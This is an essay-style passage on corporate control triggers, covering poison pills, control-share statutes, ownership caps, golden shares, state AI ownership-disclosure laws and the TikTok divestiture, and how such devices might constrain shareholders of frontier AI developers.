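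Shareholders sued, and McCormick struck down the Williams plan after a trial. She did not accept a general fear of activism as a threat under *Unocal*, because directors can't justify a defence by arguing that shareholders might vote unwisely. She was willing to assume that the company could guard against a rapid, undisclosed accumulation of stock. US law at the time let a buyer who passed 5% keep purchasing for up to ten days before disclosing the stake. But the plan went much further than that problem required.

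The 5% threshold was unusually low, but Williams was so large that 5% of its stock would have cost about $650 million, more than the permitted stake at most companies with higher thresholds. McCormick objected most strongly to the clause on acting in concert. It could treat shareholders as a group, even without an agreement, if they knowingly acted in parallel to influence control and the board found one additional sign of coordination, such as attending the same meeting or exchanging information.

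The clause also linked people through third parties. Suppose three funds each own 2%. The first talks to the second about replacing a director, and the second separately talks to the third about it. The board could count all three as one holder with 6%, even if the first and third had never heard of each other. The clause exempted directors and officers acting in their official roles, so they could coordinate freely.

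The company's lawyers said the board would never trigger the pill over ordinary conversations. McCormick answered that shareholders have to plan around what a board could do. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in November 2021.

The drafters of the exemption for passive investors had apparently joined its conditions with "and" when they meant "or", so an investor had to meet all of them. BlackRock, which owned more than 5%, had emailed the company to criticise the pill. McCormick thought this email alone could have disqualified BlackRock from the exemption, though the board would probably have made an exception for such a large shareholder. Most of the directors admitted they hadn't read the key terms before the lawsuit began.

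Courts have been more willing to allow these defences when a board can identify a specific shareholder as a threat. In 2014 the hedge fund Third Point owned just under 10% of the auction house Sotheby's, was criticising its management and wanted to buy more shares. A court refused to block Sotheby's poison pill, which had a 10% threshold. It accepted that the fund might gain "effective negative control", meaning enough influence to obstruct the board without a majority.

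A narrow rule that groups holders together only if they have an agreement would probably count Anthropic's seven founders as one holder, because they direct their special votes through a jointly owned company. It would not cover an informal alliance of four of them. After *Williams*, a board that used broader wording to cover such alliances would risk having a court strike down the whole plan.

### Pills that future boards cannot cancel

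In the late 1990s some boards tried to stop bidders from getting around the pill by winning a board election and having the new directors redeem it. Toll Brothers, a housebuilder, had a "dead hand" pill, which only the directors who had adopted it, or successors they approved, could redeem. In July 1998 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a challenge to it. Vice Chancellor Jack Jacobs reasoned that shareholders might feel forced to keep the existing directors, because nobody else would have full power to sell the company. He also pointed out that under Delaware law only the charter can give some directors more power than others.

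Quickturn, which made systems for testing chip designs, then tried a milder version of the dead-hand clause. Mentor Graphics had offered $12.125 a share, about 50% above the market price, and was asking shareholders to replace the board. Quickturn's directors replaced their own dead-hand clause with one that barred any newly elected board from redeeming the pill for six months if that would help a bidder who had supported its election. They also amended the bylaws to delay a shareholder meeting by about three months, so Mentor would have to wait at least nine months.

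The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the six-month bar in *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro*, decided on 31 December 1998. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law gives the board the power to manage the company, except where the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Quickturn's charter contained no such limit. The old directors therefore couldn't take away their successors' power to negotiate a sale, even for six months and on a single subject. The judges added that the bar could have forced new directors to breach their duty to shareholders.

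A trigger meant to constrain a company's own board can't do so reliably as an ordinary rights plan, because the directors who adopt the plan, or their successors, must remain free to redeem it. A bylaw isn't a reliable solution either, even if shareholders adopt it. In *CA v. AFSCME* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a proposed shareholder bylaw that would have required the board to reimburse successful challengers for their election expenses, because the directors' duties might sometimes require them to refuse.

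The law also varies by state. A federal court applying Georgia law upheld a dead-hand pill in 1997. A developer could therefore change how likely courts are to uphold its trigger by reincorporating in another state, unless its charter made reincorporating as difficult as removing the trigger.

### Why a charter provision is stronger

A trigger in the charter avoids the defect that invalidated the provision in *Quickturn*, because section 141(a) expressly allows the charter to limit the board's power. Courts also tend to review charter provisions less strictly. In *Williams v. Geier* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court declined to apply the *Unocal* test to a charter amendment that shareholders had approved, because the board had not acted alone.

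In 1977, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld charter rules that come close to a control trigger. The charter of the Providence and Worcester railway company gave each holder one vote per share for the first 50 shares and one vote for every 20 shares after that, so a holder of 10,050 shares had only 550 votes. It also stopped any holder from voting more than a quarter of the stock. The court upheld these rules because they restricted the holder rather than creating different kinds of shares. The sample clause discussed earlier, which limits the influence of any group above 25%, has a similar legal basis if it is in the charter from the start.

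A Delaware company can now also bind its board by contract. In February 2024 the state's Court of Chancery struck down most of an agreement that gave the founder of the investment bank Moelis a veto over many board decisions. Within months the legislature changed the law to let a company promise a shareholder not to take specified actions without someone's consent, if its charter doesn't prohibit this. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis judgment because the challenger had sued too late. It considered the agreement open to challenge rather than automatically void, partly because the company could have put similar terms in its charter.

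A guardian body that owned even one share could therefore hold a contractual right to stop the board from cancelling a trigger. The board and the guardian body could still agree to end the contract. If the trigger were in the charter, removing it would normally require a shareholder vote as well, which adds protection unless the shareholder it restrains controls that vote.

Directors keep their duties whether the charter sets the consequence itself or leaves it to the board. If the charter shifts voting power when a shareholder reaches 25%, the change happens automatically and the directors have little left to decide. If it says that the board "may" halt new training runs, the directors must still decide whether a halt is right, and shareholders can challenge that decision. A drafter who wants an automatic consequence should therefore leave the board as few choices as possible.

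Enforcing a halt could still be difficult. Under section 124 of Delaware's corporation law, a company's act isn't invalid merely because its charter denied it the power to do it. A shareholder can ask a court to stop the company, and the state's attorney general can also sue, but a member of the public who feared the model would normally have no claim. If a training run took eight weeks, a three-month lawsuit would come too late unless the judge ordered a pause at the start of the case.

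### Defending a mission rather than a share price

*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) is the main warning for a company that wants to use a poison pill to protect its mission. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website of mostly free classified ads, and eBay owned 28.4%. After eBay launched a competing site in the United States, the two men adopted a pill that made it hard for eBay to sell its stake as a block. They also staggered the board, so eBay could no longer elect a director on its own, and offered new shares to any shareholder who gave the company first refusal on their stock. eBay declined, and the new shares diluted its stake to 24.9%.

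Newmark and Buckmaster said the pill would protect craigslist's culture of public service after their deaths. Chandler cancelled the pill and the new shares but let the staggered board stand. He found no adequate proof that the culture needed this protection or benefited shareholders. He ruled that directors of an ordinary for-profit company could not use a pill to defend a policy of openly refusing to maximise the company's value for its shareholders.

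Delaware's public benefit corporation law, adopted in 2013, may lead to a different answer because it requires directors to balance shareholders' returns against other interests. If Anthropic's board adopted a poison pill because a buyer planned to abandon the company's safety commitments, it could cite the charter, as craigslist's directors could not, to argue that those commitments were a legitimate interest to defend.

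Delaware's courts do not seem to have decided whether that argument would succeed. The *Unocal* test would probably still require evidence of a real threat and a proportionate response. A vague fear that some future investor might care less about safety would resemble the fear of activism that did not justify the pill in *Williams*. The statute also protects a balancing decision only if the directors are informed and have no personal interest in it, which would be hard to show if the pill kept them in office.

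The law also does little to make directors use a defence. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance interests, and they generally need to own at least 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, a 2% stake would be worth about $17 billion. Public benefit status may therefore help a board that wants to resist a buyer, while giving outsiders no way to make a reluctant board do so.

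### Debt clauses that activate when the board changes

Lenders use another kind of control trigger, called a proxy put, which depends on board turnover rather than ownership. It lets them demand immediate repayment if most of a company's directors leave office and the existing board hasn't approved their replacements. Its stated purpose is to protect lenders from a sudden change in how the company is run, but it can also make shareholders afraid to vote for new directors.

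Amylin, a drug company, had a repayment clause of this kind in $575 million of notes when two investors proposed new directors in 2009. The Court of Chancery interpreted the clause to let the existing board approve those candidates while campaigning against them, provided it believed in good faith that their election wouldn't seriously harm the company or its shareholders. This kept the clause from deciding the election, but left the power to override it with the directors whose jobs were at stake.

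A 2013 case involving SandRidge, an oil and gas company, shows how directors can misuse their power to approve board candidates. An investment fund wanted to replace the whole board, and the directors warned shareholders that this could force the company to offer to repay $4.3 billion of debt at 101% of its face value. The debt was trading above that price, so lenders had little reason to accept. The directors could have avoided the repayment offer by approving the fund's candidates, but they refused. Chancellor Leo Strine barred them from campaigning against the fund until they gave their approval, and ruled that they could withhold it only if the candidates posed a serious danger to the company or its creditors.

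The health services company Healthways had a stricter clause, which barred the board from approving any director who joined through an election contest. In 2014 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster refused to dismiss a lawsuit against the directors and the lender. Nobody was then running against the board, but he accepted that the clause could already be discouraging challengers. He didn't decide whether the defendants were liable, but his ruling showed lenders that they could face claims for helping directors entrench themselves.

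These disputes are relevant to a trigger meant to protect a guardian body, such as a rule that responds when most trustees leave within a year. The rule could detect a hostile takeover of the trust, but it could also protect complacent trustees from replacement. If the trustees could turn it off by approving their own successors, it would work much like Amylin's clause. It would be safer to give that approval to someone whom neither the departing trustees nor the chief executive had chosen.

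### Holders who already control the board

Boards usually adopt poison pills against outsiders and write the terms accordingly. When Ronald Burkle's investment firm, Yucaipa, was buying shares in Barnes & Noble, the bookseller adopted a pill with a 20% threshold but exempted the existing stake of its founder, Leonard Riggio, who owned roughly 30% with his family. The pill kept Yucaipa from building a comparable stake, and the Court of Chancery upheld it in 2010.

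A poison pill is even less of a threat to a holder with a majority of the votes. If Mark Zuckerberg wanted to buy more Meta stock, directors he can replace would decide whether a pill applied to him. A pill could restrain such a holder only if someone else made that decision, as an independent foundation does at some Dutch companies. The foundation or trust would also need to be independent of the holder, which is doubtful at OpenAI because its two boards overlap.

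Delaware courts restrain controlling shareholders mainly by reviewing deals in which they have a personal interest, such as a merger with another company they own. A 2025 statute made that review easier to avoid. It also provides that a shareholder with neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect most of the board counts as a controller only if they have at least a third of the votes and managerial power comparable to a majority owner's. A founder who met that definition might have to justify the price of such a merger in court. That review would not normally apply if the founder gave a few allies exclusive access to the company's strongest model, unless shareholders could show that the decision breached a duty to the company.

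## Statutes and ownership caps that change voting rights at a threshold

Since 1986, Indiana law has removed the voting rights of newly bought shares when a purchase gives the buyer 20% or more of a company's voting power. The other shareholders can then vote to restore those rights. This law is the closest legal model for a control trigger that is both automatic and reversible. A poison pill permanently dilutes a buyer unless the directors stop it in time, whereas under Indiana's law the buyer keeps the whole stake, and the directors can't restore the voting rights themselves after the purchase.

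### How Indiana's control-share law works

The Indiana Code's *Control Share Acquisitions* (2011) sets thresholds at one fifth, one third and a majority of the votes in director elections. Each threshold applies separately, so a buyer whose shares regain their votes at 25% needs a new resolution for its voting power to exceed one third. The law counts a group's shares together and treats purchases made within 90 days, or under a single plan, as one purchase, so a buyer cannot limit its loss of votes by splitting an order.

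Only an acquisition triggers the law. A passive fund would keep its votes if its percentage rose because the company cancelled other people's shares, which is the false alarm described earlier. Someone who inherits a large stake would also keep their votes.

A buyer who wants a quick decision files a statement describing the purchase and agrees to pay for a special shareholder meeting, which the company must hold within 50 days. Otherwise, shareholders decide at their next meeting. They vote twice, and each time the buyer needs a majority of all the votes that could be cast, as the Justice Department (1986) explained in a brief on the law. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting against. The second vote excludes "interested shares", which are those held by the buyer, the company's officers and any directors who are also employees.

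Suppose a company has 100 million shares of one class. A buyer has owned 10 million for years and now buys another 15 million, raising its stake to 25%. The newly bought shares have no votes. Officers own 12 million shares and oppose the buyer, and outside investors own the remaining 63 million.

| | First vote | Second vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares that can vote | 85 million | 63 million |
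| Buyer's old shares in favour | 10 million | Left out |
| Officers' shares in favour | 0 of 12 million | Left out |
| Outside investors' shares in favour | 36 million | 36 million |
| Result | 46 of 85 million (54%), passes | 36 of 63 million (57%), passes |

The new shares regain their votes. If holders of 5 million of the supporting shares had not voted, both resolutions would have fallen just short, at 48% and 49%. The buyer would then have owned 25% of the company but held about 12% of the votes.

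The second vote prevents managers from using their own shares to approve a friendly buyer, but the first vote can let them block a hostile one. If the officers owned 45 million shares, outside investors 30 million and the buyer 10 million, the buyer could win every outside vote and still have only 40 million of the 85 million votes, which is less than half. At a developer whose founders run the company and own much of its voting stock, this law would give the founders a veto over any large rival shareholder. A drafter who wanted outsiders to decide would keep only the second vote.

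Another weakness of the override is that a company can opt out in its articles or bylaws before the purchase, an option that the Indiana Code's *Voting rights under IC 23-1-42-9* (2026) retains. If the board can amend the bylaws alone, it can switch the law off for a buyer it likes. If shareholders refuse to restore the votes, a company whose articles or bylaws allow it can buy the shares back at fair value. But the reset is incomplete, because the 2011 text has no express rule on whether the shares regain their votes when the holder sells them to small investors. A trigger for an AI developer should settle that point, because a buyer who has lost the vote needs a reason to sell.

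### Why the Supreme Court upheld it

The law's first major test came within days. In March 1986, Dynamics Corporation of America, which owned 9.6% of the Indiana electronics company CTS, offered to buy enough shares to raise its stake to 27.5%. CTS opted into the law, and Dynamics challenged it. Two lower courts struck down the law, partly because they thought it delayed bids by 50 days when federal law required an offer to stay open for only 20 business days.

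The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 in *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987). The Court reasoned that the law let shareholders decide as a group whether a change of control was good for them, and did not let state officials substitute their own view of a fair deal. The law also did not force bidders to wait, since they could buy shares at once or make an offer conditional on the shares receiving voting rights. Justice Byron White dissented, objecting that the law could in effect stop a minority of shareholders from selling at a price they wanted.

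The ruling also rested on a state's authority to define voting rights in the corporations it charters. That reasoning would support a similar trigger for AI developers in Delaware, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet are all incorporated. It would give California much less support, although most of these companies have their headquarters there. Other states became interested in control-share laws after the judgment, according to NASAA's *Model State Control Share Act* (2023), a template from the association of North American securities regulators. The drafting committee made no recommendation on whether any state should adopt it.

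### Delaware's waiting period and Britain's compulsory bid

Delaware has no control-share law, but Section 203 of its corporation law restricts what a large shareholder can do with the company. The UK's Takeover Code requires a large shareholder to offer to buy out everyone else.

| Rule | Measure | Consequence | Reset | Override |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indiana control-share law | A purchase that reaches 20%, one third or a majority of the votes | The new shares lose their votes | Shareholders restore the votes | The two shareholder votes, or an opt-out before the purchase |
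| Delaware section 203 | 15% of the voting stock | No merger or similar deal between holder and company for three years | Three years pass | The board before the holder crosses; afterwards, the board and two thirds of the other voting stock |
| UK Takeover Code | 30% of the votes, or any increase between 30% and 50% | The holder must offer to buy all the other shares | None, except a prompt sale after an accidental crossing | The Takeover Panel, which may require a vote of independent shareholders |

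Section 203 does not affect the holder's votes. Someone who bought 51% of a listed Delaware company could start replacing directors at the next election, but could not merge the company into another business for three years without the approvals in the table. A buyer can also avoid the ban by going from below 15% to at least 85% in one transaction, not counting shares held by directors who are also officers. Section 203 therefore mainly gives boards bargaining power. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, has a similar law with a 20% threshold.

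The statute's drafting is more useful to a designer of control triggers than the consequence it imposes. A holder who passes 15% only because of something the company did, such as a buyback, is exempt until they buy more. Someone who crosses by accident is also exempt if they sell the excess as soon as practicable. If the shareholders of a listed company vote to opt out, the change normally takes effect only after 12 months and doesn't exempt anyone who had already crossed the threshold. This wait is very similar to the delay on amendments suggested earlier.

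The UK rule is a poor model for limiting concentration, even though it is probably the strictest of the three for a buyer. The offer must be in cash, or include a cash alternative, at no less than the highest price the buyer paid in the previous 12 months. If the rule applied to OpenAI, a buyer who acquired 30% at its March 2026 valuation would spend about $256 billion and then have to offer another $596 billion. Hardly anyone could afford this, so the rule would deter most buyers, but one who could might end up with the whole company. The rule lets shareholders sell instead of staying on under a new controller, but it doesn't protect the public.

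### Charter caps at airlines and property trusts

Some companies have to limit certain shareholders to keep a licence or a tax benefit. US law requires US citizens to hold at least 75% of the votes in an American airline, so a typical airline charter or set of bylaws requires foreign owners to register their shares on a separate list. If the listed shares would carry more than 25% of the votes, the most recently registered shares lose their votes first. A share regains its vote when other foreign owners sell theirs or when an American buys it.

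Suspending votes also shrinks the total, so an airline has to suspend more votes than the number over the cap. If foreigners hold 27 million of an airline's 100 million votes, suspending 2 million would leave them with 25 million of 98 million, or 25.5%, which is still above the 25% cap. The airline has to suspend about 2.7 million.

European airlines face a similar rule, and Brexit showed that shareholders can lose their votes under it without buying more shares. EU law requires nationals of member states to own more than half of an EU airline and to control it. British investors stopped counting towards that majority when the UK's transition period ended, so from 1 January 2021 Ryanair suspended the voting rights of all its non-EU shareholders. Their shares kept their economic rights, and the voting rights would return if an EU national bought the shares.

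Real estate investment trusts, companies that own property and pay little or no corporate income tax, have a stronger mechanism. They lose their tax status if five or fewer individuals own more than half of their stock by value during the second half of a year. Many therefore cap each holder at 9.8%, because five holders at the cap would own only 49%. If someone tries to buy more, the charter automatically moves the excess into a trust for a charity, usually effective the day before the purchase. The trustee votes the shares, collects the dividends for the charity and sells the shares to someone allowed to own them.

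The failed buyer gets back the lower of the purchase price and the sale price. If the excess shares cost $50 and the trustee sells them for $60, the buyer gets $50 and the charity gets $10. If they sell for $40, the buyer gets $40. A buyer therefore gains nothing by crossing the cap on purpose. Trilogy, by contrast, could hope to gain more from pressuring Selectica's board than it lost through dilution.

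These caps work partly because the legislature has already set the ownership limit and the penalty for exceeding it, so a court doesn't have to guess whether the danger to the company is real. All the other shareholders have a reason to support enforcement because they would suffer if the company lost its licence or tax status. The restriction applies only to the excess shares and ends when an eligible person owns them. Airlines make foreign ownership easier to detect by making holders responsible for registering their shares, since foreign-owned shares that aren't on the airline's register can't vote.

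No law sets a comparable percentage for AI developers, which could make it harder for them to copy the property trusts. Section 202 of Delaware's corporation law presumes that an ownership limit has a reasonable purpose if it preserves a tax benefit or helps the company comply with a legal requirement. A limit adopted purely for safety would lack that presumption, and the company might have to defend it. Section 202 also generally exempts shares issued before the limit unless their holders agreed to it or voted for it, so a young developer could adopt a cap much more easily than an established one. Anthropic's founders and existing investors, for example, could keep their shares outside a new cap by refusing to support it.

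If Congress limited any one holder to, say, 25% of the votes in a frontier AI developer, the presumption would apply and every developer would have a reason to write a clause enforcing the limit. Congress would still have to decide what to do about founders who already held more.

### How the law decides who is a controller

A percentage threshold is easy to apply but can miss a holder who dominates a company in other ways, so some statutes define control by its effect. A Florida statute covers anyone with the power to direct a company's management, whether through shares, a contract, a relationship or otherwise, and exempts brokers and trustees who hold shares in good faith for others. This definition could cover a lender or supplier with no shares, but someone would have to weigh the evidence, so a trigger based on it would not be automatic.

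Delaware has moved the other way. Its courts used to look closely at a shareholder's actual influence, and in January 2024 the Court of Chancery found that Elon Musk, with about 22% of the votes, controlled Tesla for the purpose of his pay award. In March 2025 the legislature added a narrower definition to section 144 of the corporation law. A controlling stockholder must now have a majority of the votes, the right to choose most of the board, or at least a third of the votes plus enough managerial authority to match a majority holder's power. Musk's 22% would fail all three tests. People who meet a test only by combining their holdings or rights can count as a control group only if they have an agreement, arrangement or understanding.

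In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the 2025 amendments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, rejecting constitutional objections that included a claim that the legislature had taken too much power from the Court of Chancery. The court did not settle how much managerial authority a holder with, for example, 35% needs to count as a controller.

Under this definition, Anthropic could have two controlling stockholders, because Founder LLC has 50.1% of the general vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The trust's position is less certain because employees may have a role in choosing one of those four. The OpenAI Foundation has about a quarter of the stock but is a controller because it appoints the whole board. Microsoft was not a controller when the recapitalisation closed, although it held roughly 27%. But section 203 has its own definition, which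 presumes that anyone with 20% has control unless the evidence shows otherwise.

Both definitions are used mainly to review deals between a company and a powerful shareholder, and neither removes voting rights. A control trigger could use the first two tests in section 144 because a company can check them from its charter and share register. The third test would invite a lawsuit over managerial authority just when the trigger was supposed to take effect.

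### A special share held by the government

Governments sometimes hold a single share with special powers, often called a golden share. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel for about $14.9 billion in June 2025, it gave the US government one as a condition of approval. US Steel needs the government's consent to cut its promised investment, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfer production or jobs abroad, or close certain plants early. Donald Trump or someone he designates makes that decision while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments will make it afterwards. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration reportedly warned that it would use its power.

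The share contains no ownership threshold and does nothing until the company proposes one of the listed actions, so it is an override but not an automatic trigger. A similar share in an AI developer could stop a founder from moving the company abroad or abolishing its guardian body, and no majority of investors could remove the share without the government's agreement. But it would also give one politician permanent power over the company, which is the risk 80,000 Hours saw in government oversight.

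### What AI laws require about owners

From 1 January 2027, section 1428 of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) will require large frontier developers to tell the state who owns them. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

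A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more. OpenAI is still private, so it should have to name the Foundation, Microsoft and any other holder of at least 5%. Anthropic went public in November 2026, six weeks before the law takes effect, so its threshold is 50%. Federal rules require listed companies to disclose much of the ownership information that the state list leaves out, but those disclosures don't go to the state's AI office.

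Section 1428 also doesn't make clear whether a 50% "interest" means half of the votes or half of the value. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* don't settle this, although they do treat a group acting in concert as one person. Anthropic should list Founder LLC if votes count, but it may have nobody to list if value counts, because the founders own only about a quarter of the main class of shares. It is similarly unclear whether Meta should list Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of its votes but a much smaller share of its value.

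A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists these renewals among the filings that companies should track. If an investor's stake in a private developer rose from 4% to 30%, the developer would probably have to file again, and it would arguably have no right to operate in New York until it did.

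A developer can come back into compliance by filing a form, and section 1428 gives the office no power to reject a statement because of who the owners are, so the law resembles a control trigger with a halt only in its wording. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the smallest revenue the law covers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document and up to $3 million for later ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that when the state opened its registration portal in November 2026, a spokesperson declined to explain how it would act against companies that failed to register.

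Illinois copied most of this in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, which has the same 5% and 50% thresholds and the same daily penalty but requires renewal every year. Illinois may be better at catching false or outdated statements, because it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the Act's obligations, which should include the ownership filing.

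California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains no rule triggered directly by a change of control, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. But a takeover can still change a developer's duties, because all three states add up the revenue of companies under common control. Suppose a group with $5 billion in revenue buys a developer that has $200 million in revenue and has trained a frontier model. The developer can then become a "large" one, which has to publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. These duties may lapse if the group later sells the developer. The change of control thus has an automatic and reversible effect on the developer's disclosure duties, but it doesn't alter shareholders' voting rights.

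Congress has passed no ownership trigger for AI developers, and federal proposals have mostly focused on models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require any system trained with more than 10^26 operations to undergo government evaluation before release. A new controlling shareholder would not trigger that requirement. Existing federal reviews of mergers and foreign investment can cover some purchases, but officials decide case by case.

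### Regulating the developer instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, offers the best argument for bringing ownership into AI law, although it hardly discusses ownership. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that spend heavily on AI research, for example more than $1 billion a year, instead of models above a certain size. They point out that OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger models at coding, yet almost certainly fell below the computing threshold in SB 1047, California's failed 2024 bill. Frontier companies change more slowly than their models, so a rule about companies should need less updating.

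Some dangers are also unrelated to any particular model. One of their examples is a developer that secretly abolishes an internal governance mechanism meant to guard against serious risks. A law regulating models would not cover this, but a law regulating developers could require the company to report it. The same reasoning would apply if most of a trust's members were replaced or a new holder gained a majority of the votes.

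Their trigger would not detect either event, because a developer that spends $2 billion a year is covered before and after a change of owner. They offer the idea tentatively and leave open what a covered company should have to do. Banking law, one of their models, goes further and generally requires a buyer to notify regulators before taking control of a bank.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a law applied only once a developer had found dangerous properties in its models, developers would have a reason not to look for them. A control trigger would have the same defect if it depended on a developer's own findings about which of its shareholders were cooperating. The airlines avoid this problem by requiring shareholders to declare their status before they can vote. An AI law could similarly require anyone above 5% to disclose the shareholders they are cooperating with, and suspend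 the votes of those who don't.

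## When an ownership limit stops a business: TikTok, licences and AI developers

In April 2024 the US Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which could shut down TikTok, a video app with 170 million American users, because of who owned it. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, has operations in China and must obey Chinese laws on helping the state's intelligence work. The Act is the fullest test so far of a rule that halts a business when ownership crosses a threshold. TikTok went offline for about 14 hours, and the president then suspended enforcement for a year while ByteDance arranged to cut its stake to 19.9%.

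### What the law required

*Title 15* of the U.S. Code treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary if it is based in China or another listed country, if people or companies based there own at least 20% of it, or if they direct it in some other way. For most apps, the president must also find a significant threat to national security, after a public notice and a report to Congress. Congress named ByteDance and TikTok in the law, so the president did not need to make this finding for them. The prohibition was due to begin 270 days after enactment, on 19 January 2025.

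A date therefore triggered the prohibition, and the 20% threshold was part of the test for lifting it. To have the prohibition lifted, ByteDance had to complete a "qualified divestiture". The president had to determine that a foreign adversary would no longer control the app, and that the app's US business would have no operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the video recommendation algorithm. A qualifying sale after the deadline would still end the prohibition.

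The law made other companies carry out the halt. It barred app stores from distributing or updating TikTok and hosting companies from keeping it running. A company that violated the ban could be fined up to $5,000 for each user who got access as a result, or $850 billion if it served all 170 million users. ByteDance could keep the app running in the United States only if those companies were willing to take that risk.

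Congress also limited the override. The president could postpone the prohibition once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that there was a path to a sale, significant progress towards it, and binding agreements to complete it within the extension. The prohibition therefore had to start by 19 April 2025.

### The court ruling and the shutdown

The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline. TikTok and a group of its users argued that the law violated their freedom of speech. The judges doubted that a rule about corporate control regulates speech directly, but assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment applied. They accepted the government's aim of keeping China from collecting data on 170 million people, an aim unrelated to what anyone said on the app.

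The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow, and they relied heavily on the foreign government's role. A law that halted an AI developer because an American founder had gained too much voting power would need a different justification.

A sale within 270 days was commercially infeasible, which the government did not dispute, so the halt was almost certain to begin unless someone waived it. A threshold deters people only if they can avoid crossing it or get back under it in time.

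TikTok went offline on the night of 18 January and returned the next day (Allyn and Kim, 2025, *TikTok is back online in the U.S*). Biden officials had left enforcement to Donald Trump, who took office on 20 January and had promised to pause the ban. According to Brookings, TikTok's service providers apparently relied on informal assurances from his campaign. Apple and Google were more cautious. They removed the app on 18 January and did not restore it until 13 February (ABC News, 2025, *TikTok returns to Apple and Google app stores*), so new downloads stopped for 26 days.

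TikTok's US service went offline because of the threat of penalties, before anyone had tried to enforce the law. A promise not to enforce it was enough to bring most of the service back.

### Five orders not to enforce the law

Trump then signed five orders telling the Justice Department not to act. The last, the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, lists the dates of the earlier four.

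| Order signed | Enforcement suspended until | Length of delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 | 75 days |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 | 75 days |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 | 90 days |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 90 days |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 | 120 days |

None of these was the extension that Congress had allowed, which required binding agreements. ByteDance signed those only in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Executive Functions' *Trump's Continuing Illegal Refusal to Enforce the TikTok Ban* raised the same objection on the day of the third order, when there had been talk of a deal with the software company Oracle but no sign of a binding agreement.

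Attorney General Pam Bondi set out the administration's legal reasoning in letters to technology companies on 5 April 2025, published as the Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025). Trump had determined that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with his constitutional duties on national security and foreign affairs. Bondi concluded that the law was "properly read" not to infringe on the president's powers in those areas, and that the companies had therefore not broken it. She also irrevocably waived any claims against Apple and Google for the period the orders covered. The letters to some other companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, contain no such waiver.

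Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, answers that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that a president can't set aside a law passed under that power because it is inconvenient for foreign policy. The Supreme Court has let a president override Congress on the recognition of foreign borders, but confined that ruling to recognition. Courts can also read an ambiguous law narrowly to avoid a constitutional conflict, but Rozenshtein finds this one unambiguous. He also argues, persuasively, that if the president could postpone the law whenever foreign policy required it, the 90-day limit and its three conditions would have no purpose.

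The orders worked anyway, because Congress had made the attorney general the only person who could enforce the law, and the attorney general answers to the president. Congress had carefully restricted another override but left this one open. American Action Forum's *TikTok Legal Purgatory* criticises Congress for accepting the delays, which suggested either that the security risk was overblown or that members were afraid to contradict the president.

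A drafter should therefore check whether a trigger can be overridden wherever it needs someone to act. One remedy is to let several independent parties, such as state attorneys general, a guardian body and minority shareholders, enforce the rule. Another is to choose a consequence that needs little enforcement, such as votes that no longer count.

The companies may still face some risk of penalties. Rozenshtein doubts that Bondi's promises would bind a later administration. The general federal time limit for civil penalties is five years, so an attorney general who took office in January 2029 would have about a year to pursue the earliest violations. Apple and Google restored the app despite this risk.

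### How ByteDance got below the threshold

The new owners took over on 22 January 2026, one day before the last suspension ran out and 638 days after the law was passed. ByteDance holds 19.9% of the venture that now runs the US app, according to the investment firm Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. Silver Lake, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%, and other investors hold the remaining 35.1%.

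This was a real change, since ByteDance had previously owned the whole business. Fortune (2026) points out that ownership is also the main difference from "Project Texas", ByteDance's own 2023 proposal to store American data in the United States under an independent board. The threshold probably helped bring about a sale that years of negotiation had not achieved, but its effect on control is less certain.

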